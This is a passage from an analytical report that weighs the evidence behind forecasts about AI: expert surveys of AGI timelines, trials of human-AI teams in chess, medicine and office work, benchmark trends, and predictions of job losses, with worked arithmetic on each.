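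The latest question is even less precise, because Anderson and Rainie's wording puts influence and control in the same category. It covers both a satnav that influences a driver and a driverless taxi that controls the journey. Someone who answered "nearly all" could be predicting the end of human control or only that machines will make a great many recommendations.

These percentages can't be generalised to all experts, because the organisers did not draw a random sample from a defined population. They invited people on lists built up from earlier studies, let them pass the invitation on, and counted whoever replied. Roughly seven in ten of those who gave a location were in North America. People with strong views were probably more likely to answer, and Shneiderman himself took part in both 2018 and 2022.

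The response rate was too low to show how most of the people invited would have answered. In 2022 about 238 people said yes, out of at least 10,000 invited. The true share among those invited could be anywhere from about 2%, if everyone who didn't reply would have said no, to about 97%, if they would all have said yes. The question, the target year and the respondents all changed between 2018 and 2022, so the fall from 63% to 44% doesn't show that experts became gloomier. The written answers are more useful than the percentages because they include reasons that a reader can assess.

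### When a person improves on the machine

In 2018 one respondent, Tim Morgan, told Pew Research Center that teams of humans and AI could "beat anyone, human or AI". If that were true in general, firms that kept their human partners would outcompete firms that dropped them, and partnership would need little protection. If machines do better alone, keeping people in charge lowers performance, so somebody has to be willing to accept worse results or a law has to require human control.

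Simple arithmetic shows when a person helps. Suppose a machine gets a share *m* of its answers right and a person reviews them all. She spoils a share *s* of the right answers and fixes a share *f* of the wrong ones. Together they are right in *m*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *m*)*f* of cases, which is more than *m* only if

*f*/*s* > *m*/(1 − *m*)

| Machine is right | Rate of fixing errors must exceed rate of spoiling right answers by |
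|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 2.3 times |
| 90% | 9 times |
| 99% | 99 times |

As the machine improves, the reviewer has fewer errors to correct and more right answers that she might change by mistake. Her review can therefore start to make the results worse even if she is as skilled as before.

Chess has been through the whole process. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match in which both could consult a computer. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, so the machines seem to have removed much of his advantage. In a 2005 tournament open to any combination of people and computers, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers beat both grandmasters and powerful machines by knowing which program to trust in which position.

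That advantage shrank as the programs improved. The writer Kevin Kelly reported 53 wins for mixed teams and 42 for programs alone at a 2014 tournament, but such totals mean little without the number of games each side played. Today nearly every game in the world correspondence championship, where players may use computers, ends in a draw. People could still be contributing a little without affecting the results, because two near-perfect players would draw with or without human help. But a person who adds their own judgement to one program can no longer expect to beat another good program. The partnership had a clear advantage in chess for perhaps 15 years, which is near the short end of Licklider's range.

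Chess is an unusually favourable case for machines because it has fixed rules and a clear winner. In a 2024 meta-analysis covering a much wider range of tasks, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of MIT pooled the results of 106 experiments. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, and each tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. The researchers measured differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores vary.

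| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

The first two rows describe the same teams, so a company can truthfully advertise that AI helps its staff do better while leaving out that the AI would do better without them. The last two rows matter most for the forecast. If their pattern holds over time, a partnership loses its advantage as the machine overtakes the person. The experiments compared different tasks and did not follow one task as its machine improved, so this is an inference.

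Two of the experiments, in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time, show how much the task matters. When people sorted pictures of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 63% of its mistakes. When they tried to spot fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which is worse than the AI alone. The people sorting birds knew enough to recognize when the AI was wrong, which the people reading reviews mostly could not do.

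Teams also did better at creating things, such as text and images, than at choosing between given answers. On creative tasks they averaged 0.19 above the better partner, but only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks, and the difference could be due to chance. Comparing a team with whichever partner scored higher is slightly unfair to the team, because luck partly determines which partner scores higher. Most of the experiments also used much weaker AI than is available in 2026. Stronger machines could be easier to work with, but on many tasks they also leave fewer mistakes for the person to fix.

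### Doctors with AI

Medicine has some of the best trials because researchers can often check whether an answer is right. In 2024 Ethan Goh and his colleagues at Stanford gave 50 American doctors written cases to diagnose and let half of them use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. In the formula's terms, the doctors who had GPT-4 fixed too few of its mistakes or spoiled too many of its right answers, probably because many used it like a search engine and kept their first opinion.

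The comparison favoured the machine because the researchers wrote its instructions carefully and supplied each case as a tidy summary, which in a clinic somebody has to produce by questioning and examining the patient. The same group got a different result in 2025 with 92 doctors who had to decide what to do next for a patient. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without, but about the same as GPT-4 alone, so the trial gave no sign that the doctors improved on the AI.

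Doctors also find it hard to notice when the machine is wrong. Ihsan Qazi and his colleagues tested this in Pakistan in 2025 with 44 doctors who had trained in using AI. All could consult ChatGPT's advice, but the researchers had planted errors in the advice that one group received for half the cases. That group scored 73%, and the other scored 85%.

Patients do worse than doctors. In a British trial that Andrew Bean and his colleagues at Oxford published in 2026, language models working alone named a relevant condition in 95% of medical scenarios. When nearly 1,300 members of the public used the same models, they named one in less than 35%, no better than people without AI. Users left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from several. The models dated from 2024, and users may get better questions from newer ones. But a higher score for the models when tested alone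 would not have been enough to help these users.

The strongest result for partnership comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where Kristina Lång and her colleagues randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to one of two methods. In the usual method, two radiologists read every scan. In the AI method, AI rated each scan's risk, then one radiologist read the low-risk scans and two read the rest, with the AI's marks to guide them. The AI method found 6.4 cancers per thousand women instead of 5.0 and cut the reading work by 44%. In 2026 the team reported that fewer cancers had appeared between screenings in the AI group, 1.55 per thousand women compared with 1.76, which suggests that the extra cancers found with AI were not all harmless.

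Unlike in the Stanford trials, the AI in this one sorted the cases and directed the radiologists' attention, so they didn't have to dispute a finished answer. The trial had no group in which AI read the scans alone, so it shows that the partnership does better than two radiologists, but not whether it does better than AI alone.

### Where people still add something

Office work has fewer trials with a machine-only group. In 2025 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and his colleagues asked 776 employees of the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble to develop product ideas. Compared with one person working without AI, the quality of the ideas rose by:

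- 0.24 standard deviations for two people without AI;
- 0.37 for one person with AI;
- 0.39 for two people with AI.

When one person already had AI, adding a second barely raised the average quality of ideas. But pairs with AI were the most likely to produce ideas in the top tenth, and a company that wants one very good product cares more about the best idea than the average one.

Experience can make a person less suited to working with AI, at least for a while. METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, gave 16 expert programmers 246 tasks on software they knew well. In early 2025 the programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them 20% faster. METR's follow-up in early 2026 suggested that AI sped up the work, but the effect was hard to measure because many programmers refused to do tasks without AI. This evidence covers only speed, and it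 shows how quickly a result on human-machine teams can go out of date.

Across these studies, people add most when they know something the machine doesn't. A doctor can see that a patient is frightened or leaving something out, and a programmer may know why a colleague wrote a strange line of code. People add least when both have the same information and the machine is better at reading it. Nikhil Agarwal and his colleagues found this with radiologists in 2023. Seeing AI predictions for chest X-rays did not improve the radiologists' diagnoses on average, but seeing the patient's history did. The researchers concluded that it would usually be better to send each case either to the AI or to a radiologist than to have them decide together.

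A division like that keeps people at work, but it makes supervision harder. Someone who handles only the difficult cases gets little practice on ordinary ones and may be unable to take over when the machine fails. In Poland, Krzysztof Budzyń and his colleagues studied experienced doctors who had started using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

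Licklider's first task for people was setting the goals, and nearly all of these experiments leave it out. The researchers chose the goal, such as a correct diagnosis or a good product idea, and then measured who got closest to it. A person who adds nothing to the diagnosis may still have to decide whether six more months of life are worth the treatment, and accuracy can't settle that because it depends on what the patient wants. People could therefore be worse than machines at every skilled task and still control the goals. But a patient who relies on a machine to explain the options, predict how each will feel and check the results has no independent way to tell whether the machine is serving her goal.

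## How fast machine ability grows, and how past estimates turned out

All four forecasts depend on how fast machines improve. The pace affects how long people can usefully check a machine's work. Kurzweil's forecast of a human-machine merger requires computers to be good enough by the 2030s to design drugs and cell-sized robots. Workers have an easier time if machines replace them slowly. The faster machines pass human ability, the less time people have to find out whether their safeguards work.

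Knowing the pace of progress is little help in choosing between the forecasts. Someone who learns that AGI is probably ten years closer than she thought should expect takeover, merger or mass unemployment sooner, if she expects them at all, but she still doesn't know which is most likely. Narayanan and Kapoor's version of partnership depends least on the pace of invention, because they think the slow steps come after it.

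### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 AI predictions collected by two researchers at the Singularity Institute, the earliest from 1950. Ninety-five of the predictions included a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if forecasters gave a range and, if they gave one, the date by which they thought human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving.

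The predicted dates varied widely, and experts often differed by fifty years. The most common range was 16 to 25 years after the prediction, which 21 of 62 experts (34%) and 13 of 33 non-experts (39%) chose. The fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern, which Simon's "within twenty years" also fits.

Experts and non-experts name similar dates, but as Armstrong and Sotala accept, this doesn't show that they are equally accurate. The comparison with failed predictions is also weaker than it looks, partly because there are only fifteen of them. In addition, a prediction made in 1970 could have failed by 2012 only if its date was less than 42 years away, so the failed group would contain few distant dates anyway. The wide disagreement among predictions is better evidence of inaccuracy, because dates fifty years apart can't all be nearly right.

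They also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", the idea that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. For 55 predictions, they could estimate when the forecaster was likely to die, and they compared that year with the predicted date of AI. The two dates were within five years of each other in 12 cases, or 22%. If the differences had been spread evenly over sixty years, about 17% would have fallen in that ten-year window, so the data give the idea almost no support.

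Psychologists who study expert judgement would expect predicted dates for AI milestones to be inaccurate, because experts do well at tasks that repeat and quickly show them whether they were right. Weather forecasters can check a prediction the next day, but someone who predicts AGI in 2045 may never learn whether they were right.

Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish "grind" from "insight". Grind is work that enough effort and money will finish, such as making a video game, and people are fairly good at predicting when it will be done. They are bad at predicting insight, when someone has a new idea, which is why mathematicians rarely say when they expect a famous problem to be solved. Anyone who predicts a date for AGI from growth in computing power is therefore assuming that no new idea is needed.

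AI researchers don't agree on that assumption. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news report, describes an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews. About 52% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, 19% thought current methods were enough, and 26% thought they might be. Yet 66% said AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. At least 18% must therefore hold both views, so they either expect the breakthrough within five years or think AGI already exists without it.

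### The surveys of AI researchers

The research project AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, has asked AI researchers nearly the same questions four times. For the first survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 took part. Most of them gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence", when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A smaller group gave dates for the "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions are about what is feasible, not what employers adopt.

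*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares the next two surveys. The fourth survey dates from December 2024, but AI Impacts didn't publish it until September 2026, according to the Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026).

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance: all tasks | 50% chance: all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
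| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The forecast date for machines doing all tasks hardly changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Researchers in the same two surveys also gave dates for 32 narrower tasks. Those dates moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Tasks that were already expected soon had less room to move earlier, but the difference still suggests that researchers changed their minds more about AI in general than about what it would soon be able to do.

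By 2024 the forecast date for machines doing all tasks was 18 years away, within the range that Armstrong and Sotala found to be popular among forecasters. The forecast could still be right, since any event is 18 years away at some point. The dates given in 2016 and 2022 were 45 and 38 years away, so respondents weren't simply repeating the usual answer.

The gap between tasks and occupations has lasted through all four surveys. Grace and colleagues don't know the reason, but they suggest several:

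- Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- People may have included physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks.
- They may have answered about adoption, although the question told them not to.
- Before the question about all occupations, they gave dates for four particular jobs and named one likely to be among the last to go, so they had difficult examples in mind.

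In 2023 the jobs they most often named as among the last were in computing and mathematics, their own field.

The late dates for occupations also depend heavily on the method. Each person gives three points, such as the chance of the event within 10, 20 and 50 years. The researchers fit a curve to each person's points, average the curves, and find the year when the average reaches 50%. In 2022 that year was 142 years away, so the researchers had to extrapolate the curve of anyone whose last answer was for 50 years ahead. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both fitting the curves and averaging them require judgement.

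The form of the question also affects the forecasts. Half the respondents gave a probability for each of three years, and half gave a year for each of three probabilities. In 2023 the first group put a 50% chance of machines doing all tasks 34 years away, and the second put it 17 years away, though a consistent person would give the same forecast either way. The published date of 2047 lies between the two because the researchers gave both groups equal weight.

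Survey results also depend on who answers. The 2024 survey went to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 replies, about 10%. In the comments on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a critic objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened the 2023 survey, which had a response rate of 15%. Grace and colleagues checked for this in 2016 by comparing people who replied with people who didn't, and found only small differences in seniority, citations, gender and country. That is reassuring, but people who are similar in these ways can still have different opinions about AI.

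In the 2016 survey, respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected machines to be able to do all tasks in 30 years, while those who had taken it in North America expected this in 74. Seniority and citations made no clear difference. If greater expertise led people towards the right date, the most experienced researchers should have given consistently earlier or later dates than the others.

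Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the AI Impacts surveys, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its lists. These staff may see progress earlier, but they also have more reason to believe in it. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in 2025, in which academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers. A survey with more company staff might therefore give earlier dates without being more accurate.

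### What became of the 2016 milestones

The first survey also covered 32 narrower milestones. Respondents gave 20 of them at least a 50% chance of happening within ten years, which meant by mid-2026. Each date in the table is the year by which they gave that milestone a 50% chance.

| Milestone | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | Early: the program Pluribus beat leading professionals in 2019 |
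| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant | 2022 | Missed |
| Assemble any Lego set from its instructions | 2024 | Missed |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | Roughly on time, with GPT-4 in 2023 |
| Write simple programs in Python | 2024 | Early, by about 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets a high grade | 2026 | Early, by about 2023 |
| Drive a lorry better and more cheaply than a person | 2027 | Open |
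| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2050 | Early, in 2025 |

Machines learned to write and do mathematics sooner than researchers expected, but robots took longer than expected to learn to use their hands. The Putnam forecast was 25 years too late. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best student had scored 90. The model did not take the exam under contest conditions, but its lead over the best student leaves little doubt about its mathematical ability.

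If respondents were well calibrated, AI should reach about half of the 32 milestones before their forecast dates. These eight are not a random sample, so they can't show whether respondents were well calibrated, and some of the others are difficult to judge. For example, one milestone was for AI to beat the best players of the video game StarCraft II at least half the time. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players, but that doesn't necessarily mean it could beat the best players that often.

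AI Impacts avoided judging whether AI could already do the tasks. Grace and colleagues asked about all 32 again in 2023, including any they thought it could do. That kept the surveys comparable, but it meant some respondents were forecasting an event that others thought had already happened.

The 2023 survey added questions about mathematics. Respondents gave AI an even chance of proving theorems fit for today's top journals by 2045, and of solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by 2050. The Next Web reported that in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unpublished model, many with proofs that a computer can check. Such a check can confirm that a proof is correct, but not whether a top journal would want it. If such journals accept a few, the 2045 date was nearly two decades too late. OpenAI has also made a claim about the Navier–Stokes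 equations, the subject of one of the prize problems. The prize rules require at least two years of scrutiny after publication, so a strict judge could not count that forecast as resolved before late 2028.

### Scored forecasts since 2022

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity up to 2100. Superforecasters are people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. The tournament also had short-range questions, so that the institute could score part of it within a few years. By mid-2025, AI had done better on four tests than most participants thought likely. These are the average probabilities that each group had given to results at least that good:

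| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (contest problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' average gives a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' gives 0.84. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% would have scored 0.25. The four results are closer to one surprise than to four, because the same improvement in language models led to all of them. The tournament also covered subjects such as climate and disease, and the two groups were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions. Superforecasters were reasonable forecasters in general, but they relied on past rates of change in a field where the rate was rising.

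*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces the institute's monthly survey, which asks computer scientists, economists, other specialists and members of the public for forecasts. Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of the questions, while the median expert expected much less than the heads of the leading AI companies. In a 2026 report on the future of AI research, the institute wrote that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. This assessment is preliminary because most of the panel's important questions are about 2030 or later.

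One of the panel's best-known figures, 23%, is the experts' average prediction of the share of the panel that would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The institute first reported it as the probability of that scenario, then corrected this after a critic objected, according to a discussion under *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The two can differ a lot. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance, expects every panellist to recognise it if it happens, and expects one in seven to report it even if it doesn't. She should answer 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/7, or about 23%.

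In spring 2026 the panel's median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050. To count as AGI, AI would have to outdo a professional in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation. The unconditional median date is later than 2050, because the overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8).

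Forecasters can also expect too much. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which machines become better programmers than any person in March 2027 and superintelligent by the end of that year. In early 2026 the authors graded its predictions for 2025 and found that the quantities they could measure had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, a score predicted to rise from 50 to 70 would have reached 63.

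If that pace continued from publication, the superhuman programmer would arrive in March 2028, about a year late. The scenario described one path and gave no probability for each step, so the grade is not a Brier score. The authors also graded their own forecast, though they had little reason to make it look too fast.

One of their predictions was too high, but the test used to grade it did not measure only programming ability. They predicted that a model would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, by mid-2025, and the best model scored about 75%. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that it had audited 138 of the hardest problems and that at least 59.4% of them, about 82, had tests that could reject correct answers. A programmer who solved all 500 problems correctly but was marked wrong on those 82 would have scored 84%. OpenAI also found that models had seen some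 of the problems in training, which would push scores up.

Kokotajlo's predicted date has moved both later and earlier. His median for AGI was 2028 when the scenario came out and around 2030 by late 2025. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites an update that his group published in November 2026 under the title "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". People will be able to check that forecast by January 2028 if they can agree on what would count as an intelligence explosion.

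### Overestimates and underestimates

Forecasters in the 1960s expected a machine that could do everything, and the dates they gave were decades too early. In 2022, forecasters expected modest gains on particular tests, and the gains came years sooner than they predicted. Because the two groups were predicting different things, their errors don't cancel out, and the 2022 errors don't show that current dates for AGI are also too late. A test contains only what its makers could write down and mark, and companies train their models to do well on it, while AGI also includes whatever the test leaves out.

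Forecast dates for AGI have nevertheless moved earlier in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. Sarma and colleagues think this agreement strengthens the evidence. It would do so more if the methods were independent, but researchers, traders and modellers all saw the same new products and read each other's forecasts. Sarma and colleagues also find that people who have similar training, work in the same organisation and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

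Forecasts of a single measured quantity have a better record. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a 1995 textbook in which Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and predicted that a program would overtake the world champion in 1997. Deep Blue beat Kasparov that year. But Deep Blue could only play chess, so the forecast's accuracy didn't help predict when AGI would arrive.

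### Where the measures stand

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and works out how long a task can take them before a given model fails at it half the time. By METR's figures, this "time horizon" was under four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, about three and a half hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in spring 2026. The horizon has recently doubled about every four months, compared with about every seven months over the whole period since 2019. METR says its present tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

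Epoch AI, another research group, combines many benchmarks into one index. GPT-4 scores 126, GPT-5 scores 150, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. No score on the index is defined as AGI, so nobody can use this rate to calculate how many years away AGI is.

The same problem affects METR's trend, even if it continues exactly. Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, the horizon would reach these lengths:

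| Length of task | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| A working month (160 hours) | April 2027 | February 2028 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | July 2028 | April 2030 |

Changing the assumed doubling time moves the date by up to two years, and so does changing the task length from a month to a year, but nobody knows whether a model that could handle tasks of either length would be AGI. A model that could complete half of its year-long programming tasks might still be unable to fold a shirt, or might do badly at work that can't be marked automatically, which METR's tasks mostly leave out. Sarma and colleagues report that models often reach the top of a leading benchmark within two years of its release, so new tests won't remove this difficulty for long.

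## Whether jobs are disappearing as forecast

Forecasts about jobs are easier to check than forecasts of AGI, because governments count workers every month. Three well-known predictions are specific enough to compare with those counts: that 47% of American workers were in occupations at high risk of automation, that AI would soon outdo radiologists, and that AI could push unemployment to 10–20%.

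### The 47% estimate

Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University published the 47% figure in *The Future of Employment* (2013). They reached it in four steps:

1. They took descriptions of 702 occupations from a US Department of Labor database.
2. With other machine learning researchers, they chose 70 of these occupations and judged whether computers could do every task in each.
3. They recorded how much all 702 required of nine things that computers were bad at, such as dexterity, originality and persuasion.
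4. A statistical model learned how those requirements related to the 70 judgements, then gave every occupation a probability of being automatable.

"High risk" meant a probability above 70% that computers *could* do the work, "perhaps" within "a decade or two", which would be about 2023 to 2033. But many people repeated the 47% as a forecast of job losses.

Later researchers got much lower figures by looking at what individual workers do. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn put 9% of American jobs at high risk. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98% probability of automation, but in survey data only 24% of these clerks worked with neither teamwork nor face-to-face contact. In 2018 Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini estimated that 14% of jobs across 32 countries were at high risk. Both teams relied on Frey and Osborne's judgements of what computers could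 do, so the lower figures are not independent evidence about the technology.

Job counts can show whether occupations rated at higher risk of automation did worse, though not whether those jobs could be automated. Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanez of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found that employment across 21 countries grew by 6% in high-risk occupations and 18% in low-risk ones between 2012 and 2019. The risk scores therefore gave some indication of which occupations would grow slowly, but the high-risk group as a whole did not shrink. American employers have added more than 20 million jobs since 2013.

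Some of Frey and Osborne's scores now look wrong. They gave waiters a 94% probability of automation, but restaurants still employ waiters. They gave software developers and writers about 4% each because they expected creative work to stay difficult for computers. Software development is now a standard example of work exposed to AI.

### Hinton and the radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton said, "People should stop training radiologists now." He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, by 2021, but added that it might take ten, until 2026.

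The number of radiologists treating patients in Medicare, the American insurance programme for older people, rose from about 30,700 in 2014 to 36,000 in 2023. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American hospitals were offering a record 1,208 radiology training places. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by about 35% over the same period, so their real pay rose by roughly a tenth.

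Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. The narrower claim is hard to judge because he didn't name a test. Some programs match specialists at a single task, such as finding cancer on a mammogram, but a radiologist has to notice anything that is wrong with the patient.

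Radiologists also have other duties, and Mousa cites a study in which they spent only 36% of their time reading images. If AI had taken over all the image reading, each radiologist could have handled about 1.56 times as many cases (1/(1 − 0.36)). Hospitals would then have needed fewer radiologists only if the number of cases had grown by less than 56%.

Following Hinton's advice would have left hospitals short of radiologists. Training takes about five years after medical school, so if hospitals had stopped taking trainees in 2017, the first missing class would have been that of 2022. By the end of 2026, the United States would have lacked five classes of roughly 1,100 each, about 15% of its radiologists. Even if a forecast comes true a decade late, hospitals that act on it early will be short of staff until then.

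### Amodei's forecast for office work

In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, which means by the end of May 2030 at the latest. American unemployment was about 4.2% when he spoke. It was 4% in November 2026, according to CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

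Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* contrasts Amodei's unemployment forecast with Goldman Sachs's, which expected a rise of about half a percentage point while workers adjusted. The forecasts differ enough that the outcome could clearly favour one. An unemployment rate below 5% in 2030 would support Goldman Sachs's forecast, while a lasting rate above 10% would support Amodei's, provided that AI was the cause.

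If unemployment rises as forecast, its cause could be hard to establish. The United States has 170.5 million people in its labour force and 6.9 million unemployed, according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026). For unemployment to reach 10% by the end of May 2030, the number of unemployed would have to rise by about 10 million, or 240,000 a month. It rose faster than that during the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, so an ordinary deep recession could make the lower end of Amodei's forecast look correct. Reaching 20% would take a rise of 650,000 a month for three and a half years, and no recession since the Depression has come close to that.

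The low unemployment rate so far is only weak evidence against his forecast. Suppose someone gave the forecast a 50% chance in May 2025 and thought that, if it came true, unemployment was equally likely to reach 10% at any time between one and five years later. By November 2026, one-eighth of that period had passed, so she should now give the forecast a probability of 0.4375/(0.4375 + 0.5), or about 47%. She should go lower if she expected unemployment to climb gradually, since the climb should be visible by now.

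No official statistic counts entry-level white-collar jobs, so testing the other part of the forecast requires a substitute measure. Because Amodei said "could" and gave no probability, nobody can calculate a Brier score for his forecast.

### Which executives softened their claims

Three leading executives sounded less alarming in 2026, though one of them soon changed course again. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative*, describes two of the cases:

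- **Mustafa Suleyman**, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said in February that AI would fully automate the tasks of white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. In June he said that he expected it to help people complete tasks and not to replace their roles.
- **Sam Altman**, who runs OpenAI, said in May that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then. He said his "intuitions were just off".

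Amodei's views changed more often. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in January he wrote that AI was a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he suggested that if AI automated 90% of a job, people would expand the other 10% and become ten times as productive. By June he was saying that the technology might inherently cause lasting job losses, and calling for wage insurance and a universal basic income.

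Suleyman's two statements can both be true if accountants take on new tasks once all their present ones are automated. The deadline he set in February, which falls between February and August 2027, therefore still applies to the automation of tasks. Forecasts can also change when people retell them. Mousicos says Amodei's forecast covered "all white-collar jobs", but Amodei had said half of entry-level white-collar jobs.

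*How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) describes three scenarios for the American economy, published by Anthropic in September 2026, as three levels of disruption. Truthdig's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?*, an opinion piece hostile to the company, says that nearly one in five knowledge workers is out of work by 2030 in the most extreme scenario. Assuming that knowledge workers make up two-fifths of the labour force and that unemployment among everyone else stays at 4%, the overall rate would be 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 4%, or 10.4%, which only just reaches the bottom of the range given by Anthropic's chief executive.

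Some of its staff expect far worse in the long run. Tao Lin, a researcher there, said in November that practically everyone would probably become permanently unemployable, according to Exame's *Quase ninguém terá emprego no futuro, prevê pesquisador da dona do Claude* (2026). He gave no date. He expects a long gap between when AI could replace everyone and when it actually does, because somebody has to design and build billions of robots first.

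### The gap among young workers

The best-known evidence of job losses from AI comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the latest version of a study first released in August 2025. The researchers used records from ADP, an American payroll company, to follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could speed up or take over.

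Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It rose by about 10% in the other three groups. Young people's employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). Part of this gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

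Early press reports gave a figure of 13%, which came from a different calculation that adjusted for changes at each firm. On the present measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025 and widened by four points over the next eleven months. Amodei's forecast roughly requires young people's employment in exposed work to halve by 2030, which would take a much faster decline.

Two details make AI a plausible cause. The job losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment held steady or grew where people mostly use it to help them do the tasks themselves. The losses also came mainly from firms hiring fewer young people rather than from dismissals, which is how a cautious employer would cut a job that software was gradually replacing.

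But any hiring slowdown would show up first among the youngest workers, because nearly all of them are recent hires and they leave the age group within four years, so the age pattern is weaker evidence that AI is the cause than it seems. The difference between occupations more and less exposed to AI matters more, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that it shrank when they accounted for the education each occupation required. It was also larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. They don't claim to have shown that AI caused the difference.

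### Other explanations for the gap

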